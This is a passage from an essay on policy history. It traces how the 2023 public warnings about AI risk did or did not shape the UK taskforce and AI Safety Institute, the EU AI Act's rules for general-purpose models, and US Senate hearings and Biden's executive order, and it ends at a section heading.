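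To find out whether news coverage of a scientist's warning affected the timing of policy, a researcher would have to date every story about the warning and compare the dates with officials' papers from the same weeks, such as briefing notes, press cuttings, draft invitations and successive versions of a bill. Nobody seems to have published such a study, even in 2025 or 2026. News stories are easy to search, but governments release internal papers slowly and selectively, so the available evidence comes mostly from speeches, official timetables and the recollections of people who were there.

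## Britain and the European Union in 2023

At the start of 2023 the European Union had been negotiating an AI law for almost two years, while the British government had no AI bill and didn't want one. Both heard the same warnings at the same time, from the pause letter in March to the extinction statement at the end of May. Officials in London and Brussels could also try the same chatbots, so differences in what the two governments did probably came from what each was already doing.

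### A British taskforce older than the warnings

Some British officials had thought about catastrophic risk from AI well before ChatGPT. In 2021 ministers wrote in the *National AI Strategy* that they took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning broadly capable AI whose goals conflict with people's. Members of Parliament were less prepared. According to Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, when the neuroscientist and Downing Street adviser James Phillips met a group of them that year to warn that AI models could carry somebody else's politics, one asked him, "What's AI?"

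ChatGPT made the subject urgent, mainly as a matter of economic competition. In December 2022 the AI Council, a committee of outside experts, sent ministers a memo urging them to build national capability in large language models. Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues (2023) expanded on the memo the following April in *The UK foundation models opportunity*. They wanted Britain to test these models rigorously, but also to use them for growth, public services and national security. The harms they listed included bias, false information, job losses and monopoly, but not extinction.

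On 13 March 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in an update to its foreign and defence strategy. Tech Monitor reported that ministers wanted the taskforce to find ways for language models to grow the economy and create jobs. OpenAI released GPT-4 the day after the announcement, the pause letter reached the news 16 days after it, and Hinton's resignation from Google followed seven weeks after it. None of the famous warnings of 2023 can have caused the taskforce, because it was announced before them.

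The UK government announced an initial £100 million for an AI taskforce on 24 April, after the pause letter but before Hinton's public warning. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* set out plans for "sovereign" national capability, with pilot projects in public services within six months. The government also promised to make Britain a standard bearer for AI safety. But Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented safety mostly as a way to build the trust that the public and businesses would need before adopting AI.

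Donelan had published her plan for regulation, the UK government white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), on 29 March, the day the pause letter made headlines. In this formal statement of policy, she wrote that the government did not intend to introduce new legislation at first. Existing regulators would apply five principles, such as fairness and accountability, each in its own industry. Ministers expected to add a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles "when parliamentary time allows", unless the voluntary version worked well enough. The white paper mentioned existential risk as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk, in a box about a new team that would monitor risks across the economy.

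### The company heads in Downing Street

AI companies told Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, about the dangers of AI before most of the public warnings. Dunn interviewed dozens of current and former officials and advisers, most of them anonymously. They described how Henry de Zoete, an adviser who had worked in Silicon Valley with OpenAI's Sam Altman, came to Downing Street in 2022. De Zoete told the head of the civil service that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had visited the White House to warn that they didn't fully understand what their models were doing. He arranged the same briefing for the British government. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing fake of the prime minister's voice.

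Scientists also had access to government. Hinton met Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, told him that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the US Capitol "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do. Dunn dates the meeting only to shortly after ChatGPT's launch, so it may have come before or after Hinton's public change of mind.

On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic together. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists the risks they discussed, ranging "from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak put his name to this joint statement six days before the Center for AI Safety published its sentence on extinction.

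TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller version, based on accounts from two people with knowledge of the meeting. After polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to an AI safety summit that Britain was planning for the autumn, and persuaded all three to let the taskforce test their latest models before release.

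Only a small circle had seen the statement on 24 May, so the dates in this account are hard to reconcile. The three men may have signed it already, and Sunak may have had an early copy. TIME's two witnesses, recalling events more than a year later, may also have conflated a meeting and a statement that were less than a week apart. If the summit was already being planned that day, the published statement did not prompt it, although the pause letter and Hinton's interviews still might have.

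### How much of the British approach changed

Sunak responded immediately to the extinction statement, as STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. The next day, Hayward (2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch" in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*. On 7 June, before meeting President Biden in Washington, Sunak appeared to accept the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023), but said he wanted to avoid "scaremongering". He announced the summit on the same trip.

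The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023) wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" the prime minister into action. By mid-June officials were telling journalists that the government would take a harder line. In *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, Hayward (2023) compared these briefings with what ministers had done and found that Sunak's tone had changed but his policy on regulation hadn't. Sunak had proposed no new rules, but he now described the £100 million as money for "cutting-edge safety research", whereas the April press release had been mostly about economic growth.

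The taskforce changed after that, and its new chair is the clearest link between a public warning and a British decision. In April the technology investor Ian Hogarth had published a widely read article in the Financial Times about the race to build "God-like AI", which he feared could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. On 18 June the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced his appointment and made safety research before the summit a key focus. In September ministers renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). Bengio joined its advisory board, along with the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

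Between April and September the government kept the same money and reporting lines but changed the purpose. In the terms of the first section's invented example, this was an effect on content. Hogarth got the post partly because he knew the industry. He had invested in AI companies and had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018. But ministers who wanted only a national chatbot would have had little reason to choose someone who had written that article.

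### Access compared with public statements

What company heads told Sunak in private is hard to separate from what scientists told the public, because both groups signed the one-sentence extinction statement of 30 May. Sunak put more weight on the companies. In his speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, he quoted the statement in full and attributed it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts". He then justified acting by saying that when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks, leaders had a responsibility to take them seriously (Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*).

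British policy also looks more like what the companies were offering than what the scientists were asking for. Bengio had called for compulsory registration and supervision, whereas Sunak got voluntary access to models. That summer, according to TIME, officials asked for the models' weights, which would have allowed much deeper testing, but the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials dropped the request after finding that they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They privately admitted that asking had been a mistake, and thought it more important to keep the companies cooperative.

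Access didn't guarantee success, though. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who was then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained to the government that its focus on safety was putting people off AI. Clegg knew Westminster far better than Altman did, but Sunak still held the summit. Warnings from the companies and the scientists may have succeeded because they reinforced each other that spring. Ministers who doubted Altman's motives or thought professors such as Hinton impractical could hear a similar warning from someone they trusted more.

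Sunak also had his own reasons for holding a summit. Britain had left the EU and had no leading AI company under its own control, since Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) treated the summit as an attempt to put Britain at the front of international efforts. Dunn thinks Sunak had no choice but to have Britain convene discussions, because it had no say over how anyone built the technology. These motives explain why he wanted a summit about AI but not why it was about safety, since he could have held one on trade and investment.

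### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

In the same October speech, Sunak told people not to lose sleep over extinction and added that some experts thought it would never happen. He announced an AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for everything from bias to the most extreme risks. He refused "to rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand.

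This is a reasonable argument for testing first. It is also convenient for a government, which can take a warning seriously without imposing anything on the companies. Because the experts were uncertain, legislation looked premature and a research institute looked necessary.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. British officials had been working on the wording of its declaration for weeks. Fortune (2023) reported on 19 October that they wanted countries to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", with particular concern for cybersecurity and biotechnology. The final Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries including the United States and China signed together with the EU, kept the word "catastrophic". It also named "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a source of risk. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* later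 quoted that phrase with disapproval.

In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill judged the results close to the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. Governments and companies agreed to work together on testing, other countries promised to host further summits, and Bengio agreed to chair an international report on the state of the science. Quartz noted that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals. The countries therefore agreed on a description of the danger but left each government to decide how to respond.

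Some people who had worked on extreme risks for years criticised the focus on them. Jess Whittlestone, who ran AI policy at a London think tank concerned with such risks, told Henshall she was almost worried that the attention to them had "gone too far". She thought British policymakers were neglecting harms such as inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power. Ethics researchers had made the same complaint in the spring. The complaint matters more for policymakers than for newspaper readers, because a summit has a fixed agenda and an institute has a fixed staff.

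The UK government's *AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI. By January 2025, TIME reports, the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public release, for abilities such as helping with a biological attack or escaping their makers' control. It often didn't publish its findings or reveal whether companies had acted on them, and it had no power to stop a release.

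Of all the British measures, the institute best meets the four tests. It came after the warnings, and the prime minister quoted one of them when he announced it. No earlier plan explains its date, because the taskforce that officials planned in March and April was meant to build and adopt models. But that taskforce already had £100 million and access to models, which made the institute much easier to create. Without the taskforce, a British institute would probably have come later, perhaps by a year or more, and the warnings alone might have produced only a committee. The testimony is weaker because it consists mostly of anonymous officials' recollections from a year or more later and Sunak's own explanation, which flatters him.

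### The British statute that never came

Ministers never introduced the duty on regulators that the white paper had expected. When they answered the consultation in February 2024, they accepted that developers of the most capable general models would probably need binding rules eventually, but proposed no bill. Sunak lost office to Labour that July. Labour had promised in its manifesto to regulate the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and the new government told Parliament that it would seek to legislate.

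The same kind of access then helped move policy in the opposite direction. In November 2024 Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak in 2023 about whether AI posed an existential threat, addressed Keir Starmer's cabinet. According to Dunn, he presented AI as a way for a government short of money to achieve growth and a more productive state. Simon Case, then head of the civil service, remembered "real enthusiasm" among ministers who had spent two months learning how difficult their jobs were. Starmer told them to be optimistic about AI. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and removed bias from its remit.

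When Dunn's article appeared in April 2026, more than three years after the white paper, British ministers had still not published a bill on frontier models. Hinton and Bengio were still giving warnings, so a lack of warnings can't explain the delay. Ministers wanted growth, and after Donald Trump returned to the White House, any rule on American companies risked a quarrel with Washington. Having a respected institute may also have made a law seem less urgent, though I know of no minister who gave that as a reason.

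### Brussels had a bill before it had ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The bill sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the original proposal largely did not cover it.

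The member governments, which negotiate EU laws together in the Council, noticed the gap early. Slovenia, chairing the talks, added an article on general-purpose AI in November 2021, mostly to exempt it, and France proposed real obligations the following spring. The Future of Life Institute, which later wrote the pause letter, had been lobbying in Brussels since 2021 for the law to cover such systems. The governments' ambassadors agreed on a common text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT came out. It extended some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to settle the details later.

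The famous warnings of 2023 therefore can't have put general-purpose AI on the European agenda. The only people worried about catastrophic risk who might have done so were a campaign group, whose position papers hardly any newspaper reported. The warnings could still have changed what the rules required, because the European Parliament hadn't yet settled its own version of the rules.

The Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, responded to the pause letter in April 2023 with an open letter signed by a dozen members working on the bill. They thought parts of the pause letter were too alarmist, but agreed that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They promised rules for general-purpose AI within the Act and asked for a global summit. They cited the pause letter directly and were unusually candid about how much of its warning they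 accepted. But the two negotiators had already been working on obligations for general-purpose AI in March, before the pause letter appeared.

That month, more than 50 researchers and campaigners, including Timnit Gebru, signed a policy brief to the Parliament arguing that the law should not exempt general-purpose AI and that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a disclaimer. They based their case on harms such as bias rather than on extinction. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open data sets and models, also wrote to the Parliament, with the support of prominent European researchers. LAION warned that badly designed rules could stop universities and small groups from releasing open-source models, and asked for public computing facilities so that Europe would not depend on a few American companies.

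In June the Parliament adopted a position that would require developers of what it called foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of systems that generate text or images would also have to summarise the copyrighted material used in training. These requirements reflect the ethics frame more than the extinction statement, published two weeks earlier. At the end of June more than 150 European executives, from companies such as Siemens and Renault, wrote that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

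### France, Germany and Italy resist

The Parliament and the Council then had to agree on one text. By the autumn they were discussing a tiered system, with light duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful. In November France, Germany and Italy rejected this system. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models.

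France and Germany each had a company to protect. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, both hoped to compete with OpenAI, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. France, Germany and Italy had signed the Bletchley Declaration about two weeks before, but agreeing that frontier models might cause catastrophic harm evidently didn't commit a government to regulating them, even when a suitable clause had been proposed.

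The three governments' case resembled the Stanford panel's 2016 advice against regulating AI in general. That argument was weaker by 2023, because the same model could write school essays and explain chemistry, and a company that built a product on it might be unable to find or fix its faults. The dispute threatened the whole bill, including the parts on hiring and policing that had little to do with frontier models. Attention to powerful models may therefore have nearly delayed the law.

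Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act late on 8 December, after about three days of talks. They had a firm reason to finish before the European Parliament elections in June 2024, after which an unfinished bill would have fallen to a new set of members. This deadline explains the date much better than any letter does, so the Act fails the calendar test. If Hinton had stayed at Google and said nothing, the law would probably have passed in the same months.

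### What the AI Act requires

The agreed text kept the tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, as LAION and others had wanted.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A developer that could do a billion billion operations a second, or 10¹⁸, would need 10⁷ seconds, or almost four months, to reach that figure. Providers of such models must:

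- test them, including by trying to make them misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the models against theft and attack.

The Commission can also add models below the threshold to the group, and a provider can argue that its model doesn't belong there.

In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the legislators listed risks including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last phrase appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration, and the legislators credited "international approaches" with identifying such risks. This is the best evidence that the warnings reached the European statute. They seem to have passed from scientists and company heads to British diplomats, and from there to Brussels.

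Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech to the Parliament on 13 September 2023, six weeks before Sunak did. But the Commission had proposed the AI Act more than two years earlier, so the quotation lent authority to an existing policy.

The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 and the Council in May. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

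| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on uses such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |

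From August 2025 to August 2026, providers of general-purpose models had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, from August 2026 to December 2027 for most systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. These were the rules Europe had planned longest. The proposal did not change the enforcement date for the duties on general-purpose models, which Europe had added late.

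Bengio also helped to decide what the clauses mean in practice. The Act lets companies show that they comply by following a code of practice, and he chaired the group of independent experts that drafted the code's section on technical measures against systemic risk. The experts finished in July 2025. Meta, where LeCun still worked, refused to sign the code. Helping to write a code gives a scientist more control over the result than signing a letter does, but Bengio could do so only because legislators had already passed the law.

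### New institutions or new clauses?

The two cases suggest that governments respond to a warning by adding clauses to a bill if they already have one, and otherwise by creating a new institution. The British case fits this fairly well. Sunak could create a taskforce and an institute with money he already controlled, while a statute would have needed months of parliamentary time and, in his opinion, a better understanding of the technology.

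This account fits the EU less well, because the clauses were older than the warnings. The warnings mostly affected how legislators described the risks, and perhaps how hard the Parliament fought in November to keep binding rules. The EU also created a new institution, the AI Office, to enforce those rules. Britain did have a legislative plan of sorts, the promised duty on regulators, but the warnings added nothing to it.

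The response to the warnings may have depended more on the powers of the people who heard them than on whether a bill existed. A prime minister can set up an institute in a few months without asking Parliament, but the European Commission can do little to AI companies without a law. If so, a government would answer a warning with whatever it can do quickly. The difference in powers would also explain why Britain's response was faster and the EU's was harder to undo. Starmer's ministers could rename the institute and narrow its work by announcement, whereas von der Leyen needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments to postpone even part of the AI Act.

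## Washington in 2023 and 2024: hearings, forums and an executive order

The White House and Congress took up the warnings of 2023, and scientists and company heads spoke to both. A president can give orders to federal agencies within weeks, but senators can do little more than hold hearings until enough of them agree on a bill. President Joe Biden signed a long executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, while Congress had passed no general AI law when its term ended in January 2025.

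### The first hearing, 16 May 2023

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, opened the May hearing by playing a ChatGPT-written speech in a software clone of his voice. The committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record, also gives the senators' reasons for meeting. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that they couldn't have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Blumenthal cited the public's fascination with chatbots and Congress's failure to regulate social media in time. Neither man's opening remarks mentioned the pause letter or Hinton, who had left Google two weeks before. Chatbots probably did more than the scientists to prompt the hearing.

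Sam Altman of OpenAI was the most prominent witness. The Express Tribune reported that he would dine with House members the night before the hearing, at an event Ted Lieu's office was helping to host. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman wanted an agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away, along with independent audits and safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. He told other senators that the burden should fall on companies like his own and Google rather than on start-ups, and that licences were meant for future systems, not for what models could do in 2023. He said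 a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to write, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents.

Marcus asked for a safety review like the one for new medicines before any wide release, an agency that could recall products, and public money for safety research. He was mostly concerned about existing chatbots, which invented accusations against real people and gave bad medical advice. He thought general AI might be 50 years away. Montgomery wanted rules for risky uses of AI, not for the technology itself. She told Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, that she didn't think a new agency was necessary. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, later asked whether she could imagine needing one, she replied, "Oh, absolutely."

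Senators and witnesses nearly passed over catastrophic risk at the hearing. Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the "greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his reply. He said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" only after Marcus pointed out that he had not given his worst fear. Two weeks later, Altman signed the extinction statement.

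The senators were interested in an agency but didn't agree on one. Graham compared AI to nuclear power and wanted the government to issue licences and revoke them. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had sponsored a bill for a federal digital commission the year before, so the idea didn't come from that spring's warnings. Hawley objected that the companies an agency regulates usually end up controlling it, and proposed letting people sue AI developers instead. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, warned that companies would "run circles around" ten new agencies that lacked scientific expertise. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them, and reminded his colleagues that the Senate was designed to slow things down. On the day of the hearing, Fortune (2023) reported no immediate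 sign that Congress would write sweeping rules.

### The scientists' turn, 25 July 2023

The second hearing was much more about catastrophe. The witnesses were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. All three had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which was published after the first hearing. Four days before the second hearing, the White House had announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including Anthropic, to test their models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its summary *The Future is Here* (2023), counted the hearing as the committee's fifth on AI that year.

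Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, grouped AI's risks by when he expected them. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. Within two or three years, he expected, AI might help many more people carry out a large biological attack. Loss of control was further off. He asked senators to concentrate on the middle group, because distant risks are hard to make policy about and work on nearer ones would be good practice for the distant ones. His evidence was a six-month study with biosecurity experts, which found that existing models could supply some of the hard steps in making a weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated from those findings to make his forecast. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices in this way, and the timing was close to his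 forecast.

Amodei asked Congress to secure the supply of advanced chips and protect trained models from theft. He wanted new models to pass safety tests during training and before release, and he wanted public funding for the science of testing, which he described as in its infancy. He conceded that strict standards might slow AI down substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He had also briefed officials in private, and he said they all found the results "disquieting". Part of his influence therefore can't be traced through the hearing or the news.

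Bengio arranged his proposals around four things a government can influence: who has access to powerful AI, whether it does what people intend, how capable it is, and what it can do in the world. He wanted licences, independent audits, a register of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and criminal penalties for developing dangerous systems. He also wanted several countries to run secure laboratories that would design defences against rogue AI, because some people would ignore the rules. Some of his ideas went well beyond AI companies, such as tying every social media account to a person who had shown an identity document.

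Russell, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, argued that regulators already require medicines and aircraft to meet safety criteria before sale. He said food safety experts had told him that there were far more rules about sandwiches than about AI. He proposed licences, a new agency and an off switch that providers would have to use if a system began copying itself. The government would force companies to withdraw any system that broke basic rules, for example by hacking other computers or defaming real people. He thought this would make companies study how their systems work, because they would risk having to withdraw a product whose behaviour they couldn't predict.

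Russell also saw "a window of opportunity to assert human control over AI technology" while people were paying attention to the subject, an idea very close to Kingdon's policy window. But he admitted that nobody knew how to write a rule that would ban only the systems that threatened humanity. In Kingdon's terms, people had recognized the problem before a solution was ready.

| Witness | Who should oversee AI | What developers should have to do |
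|---|---|---|
| Altman | A new licensing agency | License the most capable models, pass safety tests, accept outside audits |
| Marcus | A cabinet-level organisation and an international agency | Show before wide release that the benefits outweigh the harms |
| Montgomery | Mostly existing regulators | Assess the effects of high-risk uses and disclose them |
| Bengio | National regulators, a treaty and a UN agency | Get licences, register large models, accept outside audits |
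| Russell | A new agency and an international body | Get licences, build in an off switch, withdraw systems that break the rules |
| Amodei | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Pass safety tests during training and before release |

Five of the six wanted somebody to check powerful models before release. They disagreed about which body should do it and whether the danger was made-up facts in 2023 or rogue machines later.

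In May, Senator Richard Blumenthal had called the loss of jobs perhaps his "biggest nightmare". In July he talked about self-replicating machines, engineered pandemics and extinction, and told the witnesses that their testimony reinforced such fears. He said the parties were coming together on standards for licensing, outside testing, limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and openness about models. He also wanted the new body to fund research on defences, as Bengio had proposed. His office's press release, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, quoted his warning to "beware of what it will do if we don't do something to control it". Senator Josh Hawley's office, in its release on the same hearing, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), instead emphasised Big Tech's hold over smaller AI companies, supply chains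 and the movement of jobs abroad.

### Who was heard, and what they took for granted

The subcommittee held four more hearings on AI, covering legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach looked for industry influence in all six hearings. She went through the testimony about three lines at a time, grouped the passages into themes, and wrote memos on the beliefs about AI that the speakers shared.

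Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen, although 21 people testified. Her appendix is more mixed, listing eight of the 21 purely as technology industry. Three more, including Bengio and Marcus, have an industry label alongside another, and two others, Helen Toner and William Saunders, used to work in the industry. Industry supplied between 38% and 62% of the witnesses, depending on how many of these five are counted. The label is also a poor guide to what a person wanted, since Saunders had left OpenAI and came to criticise it.

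She found three shared understandings. The first was that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman said that his systems might one day help cure cancer but couldn't yet, and in July Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Russell estimated that general AI would be worth $14 quadrillion. Leach notes that he didn't explain the figure in the hearing, but he did in his written testimony. It is the present value of raising everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, which would require about ten times current world output. He used the figure to explain why companies would be so hard to hold back.

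The second was that AI is inevitable. Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle", and William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, used the same metaphor. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies build AI that carries American values and that strict rules would help China. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and wanted AI that strengthened open societies.

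The belief in inevitability had the clearest effect on policy, because it led policymakers to set aside the pause. In May, Hawley asked about the letter calling for one. Marcus replied that he had signed it "spiritually, not literally" and now favoured holding back wide releases until companies had good safety cases. Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but that tests were a better standard than a set period of time. In July, Blumenthal told a panel that included two signatories, Bengio and Russell, that experts had called for a pause but "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared AI to a gold rush with very few law enforcers.

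Leach goes too far in concluding that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider rules that slowed development or limited the companies' power. Both supported an authority that could refuse a licence, and Amodei told the subcommittee that a slowdown might be necessary. Blumenthal used his gold rush comparison to argue for regulation. Leach is more persuasive when she argues that senators repeated industry's hopes about AI's benefits as though they were established facts. She worked from a critical theory of how industry shapes political debate and apparently coded the passages alone, so another reader might have found different themes.

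### A framework, nine forums and a roadmap

On 8 September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Developers would have to test models before release and report incidents. People would gain the right to sue, as Hawley had wanted in May, and the right to know when they are dealing with a machine, as Russell had asked. The framework also called for export controls on chips, Amodei's first request.

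This is strong evidence that testimony affected the content of a proposal. Hawley also changed his mind and accepted the kind of agency that he had expected companies to capture. The two men didn't turn the framework into a bill in that Congress, but they did introduce a short bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that social media companies have for what users post. When Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a vote in December 2023, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected, and the bill went no further.

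Separately, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, worked with one other Democrat and two Republicans to hold nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, with more than 150 participants. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates came to the first. Schumer said that everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. Hawley stayed away and complained that the Senate was taking private advice from monopolists.

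Schumer did not take up "doomsday scenarios" until the eighth forum, on 6 December, five weeks after Biden signed his order. Bengio and Russell took part, as did Andrew Ng, who had compared the fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng wrote afterwards that he thought the extinction risk was greatly overstated and that he feared rules that would stifle open-source software. Senators who wanted a reason to wait could find one in this forum, but could hardly have found one in the July hearing.

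The four senators published their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024. Its most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence. On catastrophic risk, it asked Senate committees to work out in which circumstances the law should require testing before release, although Altman, Marcus and Amodei had all proposed such tests the year before. Schumer left the committees to write separate bills. In July 2024 the Commerce Committee approved one that would have given the American AI testing institute a legal basis, but it never became law.

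### What moved the President

Executive Order 14110 gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, on subjects from housing discrimination to visas for skilled workers. Its strictest rule applied to frontier models. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to report the training, the model's security and its safety test results to the government. The threshold was ten times the one in the EU's AI Act, and the rule probably covered no model then on the market. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³. The order also told NIST to write testing guidelines.

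Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. He did not require licences or give the government power to block a model's release, which would have needed an act of Congress.

When the order came out, Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, explained the President's reasons to the Associated Press, saying that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". The President had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. At Camp David the two men had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, which Reed said gave Biden plenty more to worry about. Russell had complained to the Senate that the same film suggests the danger is a machine becoming conscious, when he thought the danger was competence.

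Reed's story is more believable because he had no obvious reason to credit a thriller over a Turing Award winner. But the film can't explain the timing of the executive order. It opened on 12 July 2023, and by 21 July the White House had announced that it was working on an order. In June, officials had said that senior staff were meeting on AI two or three times a week. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, recalled that Biden had told them not to move at a normal government pace.

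Scientists had access to the White House. Biden's council of science advisers devoted two meetings to AI. Its members included Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the reassuring panel of 2008 and signed the extinction statement in 2023. In June Biden met a group in San Francisco that included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Joy Buolamwini, who had exposed racial bias in facial recognition. These meetings don't show that any one warning changed Biden's mind, and the order doesn't cite the pause letter or the extinction statement.

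Much of the order grew out of earlier agency work. Congress passed a law in January 2021 that required NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks, and NIST published it in January 2023. The White House issued a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, and in February 2023 Biden ordered agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination. The famous warnings came later, so they could not have been the origin of the order's sections on civil rights and consumer protection.

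The executive order's reporting rule covered AI models with the potential to help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, to carry out powerful cyberattacks, or to evade human control. Amodei had asked for tests of much the same abilities in his July testimony, four days after the seven companies promised to test for them. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had helped to draft the reporting requirements. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House. Amodei noted in his testimony that Matheny had raised similar concerns with the Senate on 8 March 2023. That was two weeks before the date on the pause letter.

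The reporting rule therefore came from people who had worried about catastrophic risk for some time and knew both the companies and the government. The public warnings probably made their proposal easier to adopt. Without them, Biden would probably still have signed an AI order in 2023 or 2024, since he had ChatGPT, the voice clones and two years of agency work to build on, but the duty to report on frontier models might have come later or not at all.

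### Why the President moved first

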